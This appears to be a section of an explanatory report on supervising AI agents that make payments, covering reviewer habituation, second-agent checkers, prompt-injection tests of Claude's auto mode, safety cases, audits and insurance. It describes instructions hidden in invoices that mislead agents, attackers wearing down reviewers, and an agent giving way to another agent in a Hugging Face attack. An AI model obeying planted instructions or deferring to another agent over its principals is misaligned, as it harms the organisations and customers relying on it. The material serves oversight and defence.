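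Outside the laboratory, Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, by Anthropic's count. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps.

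Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop. This interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't show how many errors users missed or whether they interrupted at the right moments. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the agent paused to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. A bank can't rely on this, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may not ask.

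*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks people who review code written by agents. Approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for reviewers of GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 points for reviewers of Devin. Among reviewers whose rate moved by at least five points, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter. Better code could explain some of the increase, but reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which fits habituation better than it fits improved code.

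Even careful reviewers don't always agree on what is dangerous, and a request may not give them enough information to judge. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), several people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working with files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, and the request didn't make clear what would happen in 31, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving everything inside the script.

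*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when they could see the evidence behind a request. Adding a plain statement of the consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further and speed up decisions, though with wide uncertainty. For a payment, the statement might read "this sends $48,000 to an account added yesterday". Reviewers also rejected slightly more legitimate requests. A wrong statement could mislead them, so they need a way to check it against the original records.

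Sending people fewer requests helps too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Microsoft advised the US government to reserve human review for high-impact or uncertain actions. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down by flooding them with requests or hiding a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

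*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with planted errors, as suggested earlier for refunds. It also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and ensuring they don't benefit from the approvals they give. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on new accounts shouldn't approve an agent's identity checks.

None of these measurements comes from a bank, a military headquarters or a control room. Banks have long required two people for large payments, but the published accounts of their agents contain no figures for how many of the agents' errors the second person catches.

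### A second agent or a second person

Replacing the human reviewer with another AI agent, as auto mode's 89% might suggest, may be right for routine requests, because software doesn't get bored after reviewing hundreds of them. An agent is weaker as a replacement for the second signature on a large payment.

The paying agent and the checking agent read the same material, so a hidden instruction in an invoice to pay a new account can mislead both. A person can phone the supplier on a number from last year's contract. Giving the checking agent access to independent records as well would probably improve it more than choosing a more capable model.

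Outside feedback also seems to matter for accuracy. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which outside feedback, including comments written by people, helped models repair code more than the models' own feedback did. In another study they cite, models didn't improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. Review by a second copy of the same model is similar to this kind of self-review.

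Shajari points out that employees are careful partly because they have professional duties and could lose their job or reputation, and that these pressures don't apply to software. An employee can refuse to sign and explain why to the finance director, while an agent may give way to another agent, as one did in the Hugging Face attack.

The second person is better than software only if they really check. Someone who approves 1,000 payments a day may well be worse. A sensible arrangement is for software to screen every payment and for a person to review a few large or unusual ones a day, with time to look into them.

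Even good results for a software checker need careful reading. Willison reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to trick recent Claude models in auto mode with planted instructions, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, they would support a claim that fewer than about 0.4% of such attacks succeed. But the company used only 72 different scenarios, and if each scenario counts as one trial, the limit is about 4%. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package when a project's own instructions tell it to.

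### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of British nuclear plants and suppliers of safety-related equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence have to produce them. The practice is therefore well established for conventional engineering in utilities and defence, but applying it to language-model agents is much newer.

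For the accounts-payable agent, the main claim might be that it can't lose more than $40,000 in a day. One supporting claim is that the payment system enforces the daily cap, and the evidence is a record of failed attempts to exceed it. Another is that the agent can't change the cap, and the evidence is a list of its permissions and a test of the administrator's account. A third is that someone can stop the agent before the next day's payments, which a drill can show.

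This argument would still hold if the model changed, because none of it depends on the agent's judgement. A claim that the agent pays only genuine invoices would need the thousands of trials described above, and a new model would weaken it. Writing the argument down shows the organisation which parts depend on hard limits and which depend on the agent behaving well.

The main danger is that the people who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may list evidence for each claim and never look for how it could be false. A reviewer from outside the team should therefore try to refute the argument.

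*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a review that could supply some of the evidence. It scores an agent on 12 subjects, including authority, memory, tools, oversight and behaviour after a failure. In one test, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment before the required approval has arrived. The payment must not leave, and the system must record what stopped it. The tester then repeats the request with the approval in place to see whether the payment goes through. This test checks whether the control works, which an ordinary log of the agent's actions would not show. The scheme is one author's proposal. A high average score could also hide a serious weakness, so an organisation should set a minimum score for each subject that matters.

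### Audits and certificates

An outside auditor can check whether a safety case is true. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other organisations what AI security needed most. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance, and methods for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh. A risk management framework for agents ranked tenth in importance but fourth in value for money.

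The ranking suggests that specialists see these tools as unfinished. Several contributors work for companies that sell AI audits or agent monitoring, and the paper discloses this. RAND, the research organisation that took part, had independent reviewers check for bias.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is one outside check from 2026. The US consumer lender's audit is a real example from finance, but the auditors worked for the lender.

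Certificates often cover less than the buyer assumes. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, an outside body can certify that an organisation has a sound system for managing AI, but this doesn't show that a particular agent pays the right supplier. A bank that buys an agent should ask which version the auditor tested, on what tasks and with which permissions, and what would invalidate the certificate.

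### Insurance

Insurance pays for some of the harm that the other measures fail to prevent. Before offering cover, an insurer can also demand controls such as a daily cap or a separate identity for the agent, and it could lose its own money if they don't work.

Banks and utilities already buy insurance against cyber-attacks, fraud and liability, but insurers wrote many of those policies before agents could make payments. If an agent with valid permissions misreads an invoice and pays $180,000 instead of $18,000, the insurer may refuse a claim under a crime policy that covers theft by employees or outsiders, because nobody has stolen anything. It may also refuse a claim under a cyber policy if the policy requires a break-in.

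Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording to general liability policies that explicitly excludes claims arising from generative AI. Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, wrote the exclusion. Insurers can choose whether to use it, so two companies with otherwise similar policies may have different protection.

Insurers also have trouble pricing cover for agents. They can estimate the cost of car accidents from millions of past claims, most of them unrelated to one another. Agents have a short history, and each new model makes part of it obsolete. If 500 insured companies use the same model and an update makes it misread dates, they could all claim in the same week. An insurer will therefore want to cap its total payout, which leaves the largest losses with the insured companies or their customers.

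Before the agent starts work, a company could ask its insurer whether its policy would cover the loss if the agent, using its own valid login, sent $40,000 to the wrong account because of text hidden in an invoice. It should also ask whether the answer would change if the supplier replaced the model.
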